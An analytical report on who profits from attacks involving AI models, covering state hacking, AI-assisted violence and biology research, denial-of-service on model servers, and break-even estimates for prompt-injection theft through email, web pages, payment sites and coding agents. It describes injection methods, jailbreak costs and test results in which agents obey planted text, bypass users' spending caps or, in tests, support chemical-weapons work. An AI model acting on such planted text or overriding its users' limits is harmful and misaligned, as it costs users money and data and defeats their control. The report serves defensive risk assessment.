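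Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system that carried out every stage of an intrusion without human involvement. The system compared versions of widely used software before and after each security fix, inferred the flaw, then wrote and ran an exploit. The attackers targeted French media, entertainment and education websites, and Google did not name a group or state. Such tools are fast but leave obvious traces, which should be a bigger problem for spies who want to stay in a network for years than for thieves who need only a few hours.

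States also give models work that involves no hacking. One researcher Anthropic links to Chinese military institutions had Claude build software for planning how to suppress air defences, then set its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. A Russian-speaking operative in the Central African Republic used Claude to produce pro-Russian content for a radio station and to recommend which of its staff to fire. Most of the influence campaigns Anthropic found drew little or no genuine response, and the widest reach came through state media that already had an audience.

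In all these cases, the attackers used the model as a tool against other people. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common state misuse is.

### Has a state planted instructions in a target's own application?

In February 2026, Google (2026) said it had not observed advanced persistent threat groups, most of which work for states, directly attacking frontier models or generative AI products. This is one company's view from ten months ago. In the operations described above, the hackers relied on methods such as phishing, stolen passwords and software flaws. No account mentions hackers planting instructions for the victim's own assistant.

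A criminal's attack shows what a spy might gain this way. Anthropic reports that a Russian-speaking extortionist planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated evaluation system and obtained the vendor's keys for several AI providers. The attacker then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never got access to it. The theft of the keys is one of the few known cases, along with those involving Cline and Grok, in which planted text yielded something of value.

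An assistant that can already read a minister's mail would be attractive to a spy because it would remove the need to install malware. But the message planted to manipulate the assistant would stay in the mailbox as evidence, and the assistant might warn its user about it. Like criminals, intelligence services also have methods that already work, so they have less reason to develop new ones. The lack of public cases is weaker evidence that spies are not attacking assistants than that thieves are not, because a victim is more likely to notice missing money than copied mail.

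### Why one target can justify months of work

Suppose an intelligence service values a minister's mail at $5 million. Five people working for six months at $10,000 a month each would cost $300,000, so the operation is worthwhile if it has more than a 6% chance of success. A thief who could make only $2,000 from the same mail would lose money on this operation even if it succeeded.

A model that usually resists planted instructions does not fully protect such a target. If the minister's assistant follows the instructions in one message out of a hundred, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. But if each message also has a 2% chance of exposing the operation and ending it, the service has only a one-in-three chance of succeeding first, however many messages it sends. Either doubling the chance of exposure or halving the chance that the assistant follows the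 instructions would cut this to one in five.

The Russian group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers, where it could offer them malware. It was particularly interested in people connected with Ukraine, such as officials and drone manufacturers. Most hotel guests would have been useless to it, but a few could justify the effort. Microsoft described the same method in July 2026.

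When attacks cost less to tailor, spies, like thieves, can choose from more targets. If AI agents cut the cost of an operation from $300,000 to $30,000, an intelligence service could go after officials whose mail is worth a tenth as much.

Political activists can also value a target for reasons other than money. In the spring of 2026, according to Anthropic, one French-speaking person used Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The attacker took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions, and built a search service on the dark web where anyone could look up people linked to the movement. The attacks lasted a month and used stolen API keys.

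### When one success is enough

Counting past attacks is a poor way to estimate the risk from someone who wants to kill thousands of people. Even if the annual chance of an AI-assisted attack on that scale were 53%, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of four years passing without one. The true chance is surely far lower, but the evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, such as the rarity of large biological attacks by any means. Even a small chance can matter, since a one-in-10,000 annual chance of an attack that kills a million people amounts to 100 expected deaths a year.

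People planning violence have consulted chatbots. Las Vegas police said that the man whose Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside a hotel on 1 January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. US investigators said that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May had used an AI chat program for similar research. Neither killed anyone but himself. These cases show that violent people will ask chatbots for help, but the help may not have made much difference, since information about explosives was easy to find before chatbots existed.

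The biological cases that Anthropic published in September are harder to interpret. They concern working scientists, and the company does not claim that any of them intended harm. The scientists or their suppliers got around Anthropic's regional restrictions, and some hid the purpose or details of their work.

| Subject | What the safeguards did | Help from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Blocked a grant application | Later, editing of research documents |
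| Bird flu | Confined the work to the weakest models | Mostly clerical, over several weeks |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Allowed the request, which focused on weakening a virus | A complete grant application in about an hour |
| Animal venoms | Allowed nearly all of it, by design | A collection of toxins and software for optimising them |
| Bacterial and viral proteins | Allowed nearly all of it, by design | Computer redesign and progress reports |

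These cases show that people with laboratories find models useful for research that could be used to cause harm, but they are almost no evidence of how many extremists want such help. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that in tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes knowingly supported work towards chemical weapons "in small ways" when they could operate a computer. No real attacker was involved, and both models are now old.

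### Are strong safeguards on biology and chemistry worthwhile?

The main argument for the filters is that society can't absorb a catastrophe and then adjust its defences, as a bank does with fraud. Anthropic could show that its 2025 models were too weak to help a skilled user much with dangerous biology. It says it can no longer show this for its current models, and it has restricted a wide range of biological questions on the newest ones. In the bird flu case, the filters did limit the help the researcher got, because the researcher had to use models that couldn't do expert work.

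Sceptics reply that information is only one obstacle. An attacker also needs materials, equipment, practical skill and enough secrecy to finish the work. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the 1990s, but its biological attacks failed. It killed people with the nerve agent sarin instead, though far fewer than it had hoped.

This reply is good evidence that the absolute chance is low, but a model's help can still be harmful. Suppose a group has a 10% chance of working out a viable plan and, if it does, a 1% chance of carrying it out. Its overall chance is 0.1%. If a model raises the chance of working out a viable plan to 80%, the overall chance becomes 0.8%, which is still small but eight times higher.

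The sceptics have a stronger case if people who can do the laboratory work already know how to plan it. A model's help with planning would then go mainly to people who can't carry out the plan. The two sides mainly disagree about how far this is true, and the answer could change as models get better at solving practical problems in the laboratory. The scientists in Anthropic's cases had training and institutional support, yet they still went to some trouble to use Claude.

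Here too, one developer's filter may only redirect a determined user to another model. After Claude refused requests, the platform that served the chikungunya researchers began sending sensitive questions to more permissive models. Its operator also regained access to Claude within days of a ban. Anthropic's June policy framework (2026) calls for governments to invest in making biological attacks harder to carry out. Sceptics could also support this, since it strengthens the obstacles they think matter most, whichever model an attacker uses.

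Strict filters also block honest researchers, who far outnumber attackers. Blocking them seems justified for a short list of agents that could kill very large numbers of people. It is harder to justify for toxins that are also promising medicines, where the same question may come from a drug designer or a poisoner. For advanced work of this kind, Anthropic favours access programmes that check who the user is.

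### Attacks that waste money or block a service

Language models are expensive to run, so an attacker can do damage just by requesting very long answers. These increase the bill for an operator that pays a developer by the token. If the operator runs the model on its own machines, other users may have to wait.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, tested the second kind of attack on open models in a laboratory. Earlier attacks tried to make a model write answers that were as long as possible, but this mostly slowed the attacker's own requests. Even when half to three quarters of the requests were hostile, other users waited only about 3% to 6% longer for an answer to begin, because the software that serves the model works on many requests at once and can start a new one whenever another finishes.

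The researchers therefore targeted the graphics card's memory, which all requests share. When long answers fill it, new requests queue, and the software may discard half-finished answers and compute them again. Using requests in plain English, the researchers increased the average wait for a first word from 0.15 seconds to 11 seconds on one model, and from 0.13 seconds to 98 seconds on another.

Plain-text requests cost 100 to 500 times less to prepare than ones that a program had optimised to produce long answers. In the main tests, running a whole attack cost between $0.42 and $1.18 whichever method the researchers used, and plain text was not always the cheapest. In the profit formula, plain text reduces the fixed cost F but leaves the running cost, N × c, roughly unchanged.

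The attack also needed a program that estimated how full the memory was and timed the requests, so a prankster could not reproduce it just by typing. Most of the tests used one graphics card and set no customer quotas. Spreading the model over eight cards largely defeated the attack, and Wang and colleagues say quotas and limits on answer length would weaken it.

Running up an operator's bill takes less skill. At the researchers' assumed price of $1.50 per million output tokens, an answer of 8,000 tokens costs 1.2 cents, so 10,000 such answers would cost the operator $120, or $1,200 with a model ten times as expensive. An attacker using a free public chatbot would pay nothing.

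It is less clear who gains from these attacks. Wang and colleagues say an attack is worthwhile only if the damage outweighs its cost, but the attacker doesn't earn money from the damage. A thief with a stolen key could run up the same bill and also sell the answers. An extortionist could demand money to stop, but an operator that can cap usage within an hour has little reason to pay much. A rival might benefit from an outage but would risk a lawsuit. Website owners who trap unwanted AI agents in endless text have a clearer motive, since the agents may stop coming. Otherwise, these attacks seem best suited to people who hold a grudge or are bored.

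### The rules that replace profit

| Attacker | When an attack is worthwhile | What to look at when judging the risk |
|---|---|---|
| States and political activists | One target's value, multiplied by the chance of success, exceeds the cost of the effort and of exposure | Who uses the application, and what it can read or do |
| People seeking mass harm | There seems to be a real chance of one catastrophe | How much the model adds to that chance |
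| Pranksters and disruptors | The amusement or satisfaction is worth a few minutes | How easy the attack is, and how many people can try it |

Pranks take so little effort that pranksters hardly need them to succeed. Someone can enjoy adding a line to a web page instructing models to output random numbers, even if they never learn whether a model did. This helps explain why the web has so many disruptive instructions, including a few to delete files.

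A small obstacle such as a login, a daily limit or a short wait may therefore be enough to make a prankster give up, but it would barely delay an intelligence service that has set aside six months to attack one mailbox.

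## Which attacks are profitable at scale?

Under mid-range assumptions, reselling stolen access is the only one of six common attacks that is clearly profitable. Promotional text and refund tricks roughly cover their costs but earn little. Planting instructions in email, web pages or code loses money at small scale, though email could become profitable if a thief sent enough of it. Most inputs to these estimates are guesses, so the estimates are better for finding what would change whether an attack is profitable than for forecasting attackers' income.

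### A mail campaign, step by step

Suppose a thief sends 10,000 emails with hidden instructions for mail assistants.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Messages (N) | 10,000 | Assumed |
| Cost per message (c) | $0.001 | Assumed; about 12 times the 2008 price of spam delivery |
| Kit that writes the messages (F) | $150 | Advertised price, from Proofpoint |
| Messages read by an agent able to act (a) | 5% | Assumed |
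| Obedient agents that lead to a cash-out (q) | 10% | Assumed |
| Value of one success (V) | $500 | Assumed |
| Expected penalty (P) | $0 | Assumed |

The thief reaches 500 agents that can act. Each one that obeys is worth $50 on average, which is 10% of $500. The messages cost $10 and the kit $150, so the thief needs 3.2 obedient agents out of 500 to recover $160. The profit formula gives the same answer:

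break-even s = (0.001 + 150 / 10,000) / (0.05 × 0.10 × 500) = 0.016 / 2.5 = 0.64%

The thief's own time changes the result. Twenty hours at $50 an hour adds $1,000 to the fixed cost:

break-even s = (0.001 + 1,150 / 10,000) / 2.5 = 0.116 / 2.5 = 4.64%

The best evidence on the real success rate, s, comes from a public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In the contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to get 13 models to carry out planted instructions without telling the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It averaged 4.82% for agents using tools such as mail, which is almost exactly the rate at which the thief breaks even.

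A real thief would probably succeed less often than the contestants, who could read the conversation before writing their text and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound. But the averages are lowered by failed drafts, and a thief would send only the best draft. When the organisers replayed attacks that had already worked somewhere, 2.5% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may resist better. A middle estimate of 1% seems reasonable for a stranger's email, but the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

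At 1%, five agents obey and the thief expects $250. That is a $90 profit before counting the thief's time and a $910 loss after. The thief has a 61% chance of earning nothing, because the expected number of cash-outs is only one half.

The cost of delivering an attack has little effect on whether it is profitable. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes planting instructions in the description of a €0.02 bank transfer, which the bank's assistant read when the customer asked about recent transactions. In the mail example, raising the cost per message from $0.001 to $0.02 increases the break-even rate only from 4.64% to 5.4%.

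Volume matters far more. If the thief sends a million messages for the same labour and kit, the break-even rate falls to 0.086%. At 1% obedience, the campaign would make almost $23,000. Yet by July 2026 Proofpoint had not seen hidden text in email used regularly or at large scale. One explanation is that the assumed values of a, q and V are too generous. TechRepublic's *Scammers Are Targeting AI Agents* cites Microsoft's count of almost 250,000 organisations using agents built with its Copilot Studio, but we can't tell from that count what share of mailboxes has an agent that can do anything useful for a thief. Filters would also catch a million similar messages more easily than 10,000.

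### Hidden text as an extra

Prompt injection looks more profitable for a fraudster who is already emailing people. On 22 October 2026, Sublime Security, an email security company, observed fake invoices for about $88,000 that contained hidden instructions for mail agents. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that the senders wrote mostly to financial controllers, posed as their companies' founders or chief executives, and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire.

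The fraud aimed at people already pays for research and delivery, so the hidden text has to earn back only its own cost. Suppose the fraudster writes to 1,000 controllers, 5% of them have an agent able to act, and 1% of the agents that obey the hidden text lead to a payment. Each agent that obeys is worth $880 on average, so a $150 kit pays for itself if 0.34% of the agents obey. If the firms required two people to approve large invoices, that 1% might fall to 0.01%, which would raise the break-even rate to 34%.

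Hidden text can also help a fraud that gets its money by deceiving people rather than by making an agent pay. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, write that almost all the injections Sublime had seen in real attacks were meant to trick AI security tools into judging a message harmless. If a phishing campaign would otherwise earn $5,000, hidden text that gets 4% more messages past the filter adds about $200.

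### Promotional text on web pages

Khodayari and colleagues found 1,040 injections promoting products or content on 35 hosts, or about 30 per host. Suppose a small firm spends an hour, worth $50, adding such text to 30 pages, which comes to $1.67 per page. Suppose also that over a year, a model reads each page 100 times for someone choosing a product, 1% of the recommendations lead to an extra sale, and each sale earns $50.

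break-even s = 1.67 / (100 × 0.01 × 50) = 3.3%

Only the number of pages per host is measured. The evidence for s ranges from 0.6%, the rate at which closed models followed planted text when summarising pages, to around 40% in the Cornell Tech experiment on recommendations. If s is 5%, the firm spends $50 and earns $75.

The risk of a penalty could reverse this. If the firm makes $50,000 a year from search visitors and the text creates a 1% chance of losing half of them, the expected loss, P, is $250 and the break-even rate rises to 20%. The trick therefore suits a new website with no search traffic to lose, or a seller of something expensive. A consultant who earns $5,000 from a new client would break even at 0.03%, ignoring the penalty.

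### Payment instructions on web pages

The fake manual containing instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence was part of a group of ten online projects that led to similar websites. Suppose ten such sites cost $10 each plus $200 of work in total, or $30 per site. Suppose also that each site gets 20 visits from agents with money and permission to spend it, and that half the payments by agents that follow the instructions go through.

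break-even s = 30 / (20 × 0.50 × 3) = 100%

Every agent would have to obey. The price and the number of sites come from a real case, but the other inputs are assumed. Zscaler, which found the sites, got four of 26 models to pay, but its test agent had no spending limit. Two of the four were older Llama models. Every payment the scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received was larger than the site requested, so there is no sign that any agent paid.

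SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* quotes Zscaler's Amit Banker, who suspects that scammers ask for $1 to $5 to stay within agents' spending limits. On the assumptions above, an obedient agent is worth $1.50 to a scammer. A $5,000 request like the one Forcepoint found would earn as much if it went through once in 3,300 times, so larger requests could still be profitable where owners set no limit.

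A limit offers less protection if the agent can change it. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) describes tests at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten leading models bypassed their users' policies to lift spending caps.

Cheating an agent that already intends to buy may be easier than persuading one to pay a stranger. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers. Nine models fell for a seller's trap at least once, and 79% of these failures involved repeat charges or charges above the seller's list price. A shop that overcharged by $0.50 on 5% of 10,000 agent purchases would gain $250.

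Attackers could also profit by manipulating the stock market. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) tests false reports on trading agents and estimates that one report could induce each affected agent to place a $16,000 order. An attacker who had traded beforehand would gain about $10 per affected agent, and posting the report would cost almost nothing. If labour cost $1,000 and 5% of agents acted on the report, the attacker would need 2,000 agents reading the same feed to break even. A broker would also have a record of the attacker's trades, so P is higher than for an anonymous web page.

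### Credential theft through coding agents

Suppose a thief plants instructions in 1,000 bug reports and project files, which costs $0.10 each plus $1,000 of work. Agents that can reach a password or key read half of them, and 20% of the thefts yield something the thief can sell for $200.

break-even s = 1.10 / (0.5 × 0.20 × 200) = 5.5%

Only the success rate, s, was measured. In the contest, 2.51% of attempted attacks on coding agents succeeded, again with a full view of the conversation. At a more cautious rate of 1%, the thief earns $200 and loses $900.

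A few targets are worth more than the average. A token for publishing a popular package might be worth $5,000 to someone who wants to spread malware, and at that price the break-even rate is 0.22%. But a thief who can get a malicious package installed doesn't need the agent to follow a planted instruction, because the package's code runs regardless. If agents follow planted instructions 2.51% of the time, an instruction must be read about 40 times to match one run of malware with the same access. Planted text makes most sense where a thief can get text to an agent but can't run a program, as in the Cline case.

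### Refunds

A customer who spends ten minutes trying to talk a chatbot into a refund uses $3 worth of time. A 1% chance of losing a $100 account adds $1, for an expected cost of $4 per attempt. If half the chatbot's promises lead to a payment and the average refund is $60, the customer breaks even when the chatbot promises a refund in 4 / (0.50 × 60), or 13.3%, of attempts.

Jingyu Zhang's tests suggest a success rate (s) of about 15% against shop, bank and car-dealer chatbots and 56% against an airline's, if a promise from the chatbot counts as a success. A customer who can try several wordings might do better, but a business that has a person check refunds might pay almost none of them.

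At a 15% success rate, five attempts bring in an average of $22.50 and cost $20 in time and risk. Even with the most favourable values in the table below, five attempts would earn only about $650. A fraudster who wants to do this hundreds of times needs new accounts, and if each costs $10, the break-even success rate on the middle assumptions rises to 47%. A customer may therefore profit from a trick that would not be profitable for a gang.

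### Resale of stolen access

Reselling a stolen key doesn't require persuading a model to obey, so s is 100%. Suppose a seller spends $1 to find each of 100 keys, plus $1,000 on a website and scanning tools. Ten of the keys work and have customers. Each provides $2,000 of usage at official prices before somebody shuts it off, and the seller charges 10% of that.

The seller takes in 10 × $200, or $2,000, and spends $1,100, for a profit of $900. An expected penalty of $900 would eliminate that profit. The discount is within the range that real sellers advertise, but the number of keys and their usage are assumptions.

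Each working key has to provide $1,100 of usage for the seller to break even. If every owner set a spending limit of $500, the seller would lose $600 on each key. Some owners have lost hundreds of times more than that limit, though such losses are unlikely to be typical.

### The six attacks compared

The table gives low, middle and high values from the attacker's point of view. The cost per placement includes a share of the fixed cost and penalty and stays the same across all three cases. An attack with a break-even rate above 100% loses money even if every model follows the attacker's instructions.

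| Attack and cost per placement | Readings (a) | Cash-out (q) | Value (V) | Break-even s | Assumed s | Verdict at middle values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail campaign, $0.116 | 1% / 5% / 10% | 2% / 10% / 20% | $200 / $500 / $2,000 | 290% / 4.6% / 0.29% | 0.1% / 1% / 5% | Loses |
| Promotional text, $1.67 | 10 / 100 / 1,000 | 0.1% / 1% / 3% | $20 / $50 / $500 | 830% / 3.3% / 0.01% | 0.6% / 5% / 40% | Just pays |
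| Payment instructions, $30 | 2 / 20 / 500 | 10% / 50% / 80% | $1 / $3 / $5 | 15,000% / 100% / 1.5% | 0.2% / 5% / 15% | Loses |
| Credential theft, $1.10 | 0.05 / 0.5 / 5 | 5% / 20% / 30% | $20 / $200 / $5,000 | 2,200% / 5.5% / 0.015% | 0.1% / 1% / 2.5% | Loses |
| Refunds, $4 | 1 | 2% / 50% / 80% | $20 / $60 / $300 | 1,000% / 13% / 1.7% | 2% / 15% / 56% | Just pays |
| Resale of access, $11 | 1 | 2% / 10% / 30% | $5 / $200 / $10,000 | 11,000% / 55% / 0.37% | 100% | Pays |

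Every attack is profitable in the high case and far from it in the low case. We can find out which input matters most by changing one at a time and keeping the others at their middle values. For mail, one of these inputs is the number of messages, which ranges from 1,000 to a million.

| Attack | Most influential input | Break-even s at its low value | Break-even s at its high value |
|---|---|---|---|
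| Mail campaign | Number of messages | 46% | 0.09% |
| Promotional text | How often models read the page for shoppers | 33% | 0.33% |
| Payment instructions | Visits by agents that can pay | 1,000% | 4% |
| Credential theft | Value of the credential | 55% | 0.22% |
| Refunds | Share of promises that the business pays | 330% | 8.3% |
| Resale of access | Income from each key before shut-off | 2,200% | 1.1% |

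Researchers measure the model's obedience more often than any other input, but it is not the most uncertain one in any of the six. An operator can control some of the other inputs directly. For example, a shop can require approval for refunds, and the owner of a key can set a spending limit.

### Why obedience in a summary says little about payment

Khodayari and colleagues warn against using a rate from the web study, such as 0.6%, as the chance that an agent will pay a thief, because a real agent's behaviour also depends on the operator's instructions and the rules for using each tool.

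| Test | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising web pages, closed models (Khodayari and colleagues) | Following the planted text | 0.6% |
| Summarising web pages, small models (Khodayari and colleagues) | Following the planted text | 4.2% |
| Contest, agents with tools (Dziemian and colleagues) | Carrying out a harmful action and hiding it | 4.82% |
| Fake software manual (Zscaler) | Paying $3 | 4 of 26 models |

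Payment tests show how much an attack's success rate depends on the set-up. For *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) collected 4,371 attacks from a public contest to get money out of a simulated bank's payment agent, then replayed them on 14 models. When the agent could pay anyone, it requested a payment in 10.9% of trials. When its rules allowed only listed recipients, it paid an unlisted one in 140 of 76,842 trials, or 0.18%. In one of these restricted set-ups, the agent requested a payment in 79.4% of trials, but nearly all of these were to the approved recipient and would have earned the attacker nothing.

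These attackers typed directly to the agent, so the figures may overstate the risk from text planted by a stranger. A few people also produced most of the 140 failures, 67 of which came from one session. When a separate program checked each recipient before the money moved, none of 69,297 trials ended in a forbidden payment. Uchibeke's company makes the program, but the result is plausible because the program compares the recipient with a list and doesn't use anything the attacker has told the model.

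Success also depends on the planted text, which works better when it asks for something the user might expect. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes ten tasks in which an agent had to read a record written by someone else, such as a friend's payment. A standard benchmark attack, which posed as the user and asked for money to be sent to an outside account, failed on every model. Requests that seemed to come from the other person worked best. In one task, the planted text posed as the friend and asked for a refund to be sent to the friend's sister instead.

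*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) found similar differences in 20 trials with two Claude models that operated a cryptocurrency wallet. Both models ignored a false invoice and an advertisement for a fake investment pool, but proposed a deposit to a fake service they found in technical documentation. The researchers had told them that they were working in a test environment, which may have made the models more careful.

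An attack success rate measured on summarising tasks can be too high for payments, because an agent may hesitate before spending money, or too low, because a thief can make the payment look like part of the job. It also leaves out q. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Forcepoint's researcher says a browser assistant that can only summarise is low-risk, because the harm grows with what the agent is allowed to do.

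### More agents that pay, or fewer that obey

*Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that six major banks expect new fraud and payment risks as shopping agents spread. If agents that can make payments became ten times more common, *a* would rise tenfold for mail and payment pages. A defence that cut obedience tenfold would reduce *s* for every attack except resale. The table shows the effect on profit, using the middle values. The refund row covers five attempts.

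| Attack | Now | Ten times more paying agents | One tenth of the obedience | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail campaign | −$910 | +$1,340 | −$1,135 | −$910 |
| Promotional text | +$25 | +$25 | −$43 | −$43 |
| Payment instructions | −$285 | −$150 | −$299 | −$285 |
| Credential theft | −$900 | −$900 | −$1,080 | −$1,080 |
| Refunds | +$2.50 | +$2.50 | −$17.75 | −$17.75 |
| Resale of access | +$900 | +$900 | +$900 | +$900 |

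If paying agents became more common, the mail campaign would become profitable. Payment pages would still lose money, but less than before. A scammer with 100 sites instead of ten would make about $300 if each site still attracted as many agents, but the sites would compete for some of the same visitors.

A tenfold cut in obedience is realistic for at least some models. *SecPO* (2026) describes a training method that reduced the success of adaptive attacks on an open Qwen model by about that much. The method also raised the average cost of finding a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90. For a mass mailer, the tenfold drop in s matters far more than the higher search cost. It removes 90% of the income, while adding $29 to the fixed cost only raises the break-even rate from 4.64% to 4.76%.

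Even an obedience rate of 0.1% may not stop the largest campaigns, because a thief who sent a million emails would still make about $350. And if defences cut obedience tenfold while agents that can make payments became ten times more common, the total stolen through emails and payment pages would stay the same, even though each agent would be much safer.

### Jailbreaks for fraud

As with hacking, a jailbreak for fraud is worth only what it adds to the profit from an unrestricted substitute.

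The bypass can be very cheap. *The Trojan Example* (2025) puts an automated attempt at about $0.0185 in model fees, using GPT-4o as the target. If a fraudster needs 1,000 requests and pays for a new attempt each time, the bypass costs $18.50. Suppose the fraudster also expects one ban, at a cost of $50, and would make $5,000 from the same scam with an open-weight model. The jailbroken model then has to raise profits by $68.50, or 1.4%, to cover these costs.

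The fraudster would gain $31.50 from the jailbreak if it improved results by 2%, and lose $68.50 if it didn't improve them at all. Only the price of the attempt is measured. The better model may add very little to scam emails, since a good open-weight model already writes fluently, but it might help more with a fraud that needs hours of convincing conversation with each victim. In either case, the sums are small compared with the $5,000, so blocking the jailbreak would cost this fraudster little.

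### How wide the uncertainty is

The break-even rate varies between the low and high cases by a factor of 600 for refunds and 150,000 for credential theft. These ranges probably exaggerate the uncertainty, because an attacker is unlikely to have the best or the worst value for every input. Some inputs also offset each other, as when a larger payment raises V but attracts more checks, which lowers q.

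A more realistic guess is that a, q, V and s are each off by a factor of about three, independently and in either direction. These errors partly cancel when the four are multiplied, so the product is typically off by a factor of nine (3 raised to the square root of 4). The mail campaign needs 4.6 times the assumed obedience to break even, and credential theft needs 5.5 times. Both figures are below nine, so both attacks could easily be profitable. Promotional text and refunds are too close to break-even to tell.

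Payment pages fall short of breaking even by a factor of 20, which is outside this margin, but the number of agents able to pay is uncertain by more than a factor of three and is likely to grow. The calculation alone is also weak evidence that resale is profitable, because the seller's costs are more than half the income. The better evidence is that sellers have stayed in business and victims have received the bills.

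## Is theft by prompt injection as rare as it looks, and why?

Under the middle assumptions of the profit estimates, a thief who sent a million emails with hidden instructions would make money, but nobody has reported such a campaign. As of early December 2026, there were only about three known cases in which planted text misled a model into giving up something valuable: Cline's publishing token, the cryptocurrency linked to Grok, and an AI vendor's keys.

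Researchers keep finding new ways to steal data by prompt injection. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes University of Washington tests of seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, an instruction on one web page could make the agent read the user's data on another website, which browsers have been designed to prevent since 1995.

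### Do other targets pay better?

Proofpoint's explanation is that deceiving people still works well enough, though the company says this is speculation. It expects more attempts once there are more applications worth attacking. If the explanation is right, criminals should use injection mainly where a model stands between them and a person they want to deceive.

The known attempts fit this well. The seller of "military glasses" wanted to get an advert past an AI reviewer, and nearly all the injections that Sublime Security saw in real attacks targeted AI security tools. Even the €0.02 bank transfer in Vissers and Van hamme's test only made the bank's assistant deliver a convincing phishing message, so a thief would still have had to deceive the customer.

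However, this explanation doesn't account for why attacking agents earns criminals less than attacking people. It also fits established gangs better than newcomers, who have no phishing business to take time away from.

### Are there too few agents worth robbing?

Google offered a related reason in April 2026. It said that attackers had regarded indirect injection as exotic and difficult, and that hijacked AI systems often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably. If this is the main limit, thefts should cluster where agents already hold money or keys, and should increase as more agents hold them.

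Cryptocurrency fits the prediction. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists* counts at least six times in 18 months that someone drained an agent's wallet, though not always with planted text. Coding agents fit it less well. They are common and often run on computers full of credentials, but the Cline incident is the only well-documented case of someone using planted text to steal a credential from a coding agent. Thieves who want programmers' keys usually publish malicious packages instead. A shortage of capable agents may explain why thieves leave shopping assistants alone, but not why they so rarely use planted text against programmers.

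### Do models obey too rarely?

Willison describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and extract a secret from it. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had a short list of things it must never do in response to an email. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, all of which failed.

If the attempts were independent, we could be 95% confident that the true success rate was below 0.05%. At 0.05%, the thief with a million emails would collect $1,250 but spend $900 more than that. However, many of the attempts were probably similar, and Willison warns that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed.

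A mass mailer also doesn't need to defeat the best assistants. Suppose nine in ten assistants obey 0.05% of the time and the rest 5%. The average is about 0.55%, and the same campaign makes roughly $11,500, nearly all of it from the weak assistants. Weak assistants seem to be common. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reports on a review of 100 agents in commercial use, in which only 11% resisted a single hostile document.

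Attackers may not need much skill either. OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to write injections, and it succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, but a criminal group could try to build a cruder version from an open-weight model.

Proofpoint and Google saw few serious attempts, so thieves mostly aren't trying. If the main obstacle were that models often don't follow injected instructions, we would expect to see many failed attempts, just as spam folders are full of messages that nobody answers. Unreliable models could still explain why thieves don't try, but only if thieves expect to fail.

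### Is the loot too hard to sell?

If the obstacle to theft is turning a break-in into money, we should see break-ins that earn nothing, as in the Cline case. We should also see thieves prefer agents that pay out directly, as in the Grok case.

But a thief who takes over a mailbox by phishing has the same trouble selling its contents, and phishing is still common. That trouble makes all data theft less profitable, so it can't explain why thieves prefer phishing to injection. Passwords and keys are also easier to sell than invoices and private letters, because they have established buyers.

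### Do the defences work?

Google has published one of the fuller accounts of an operator's defences. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes several layers that protect Gemini in products such as Gmail and Docs.

| Layer | What it does | How Google updates it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Ask the user to confirm actions, clean web addresses, restrict which tools can follow one another | By changing settings, which is the fastest method |
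| Classifiers | Look for planted instructions | By retraining them on new attacks |
| Checks by a language model | Judge content under written instructions | By rewriting those instructions |
| Model hardening | Trains Gemini to ignore commands in the material it reads | By further training |

Some of these layers would work even if the model obeyed an attacker. For example, cleaning web addresses is meant to stop leaks through image addresses, as in EchoLeak. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated tools, outside researchers and public reports, then generates variants of each. It measures a defence's effect by testing its products with and without that defence. Gavish says attacks now succeed less often but gives no rates.

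VentureBeat reports that attackers in Anthropic's tests hijacked a browser agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. With Opus 5, the rate fell to zero across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers still succeeded in 2.0% of scenarios when they had 15 tries at each.

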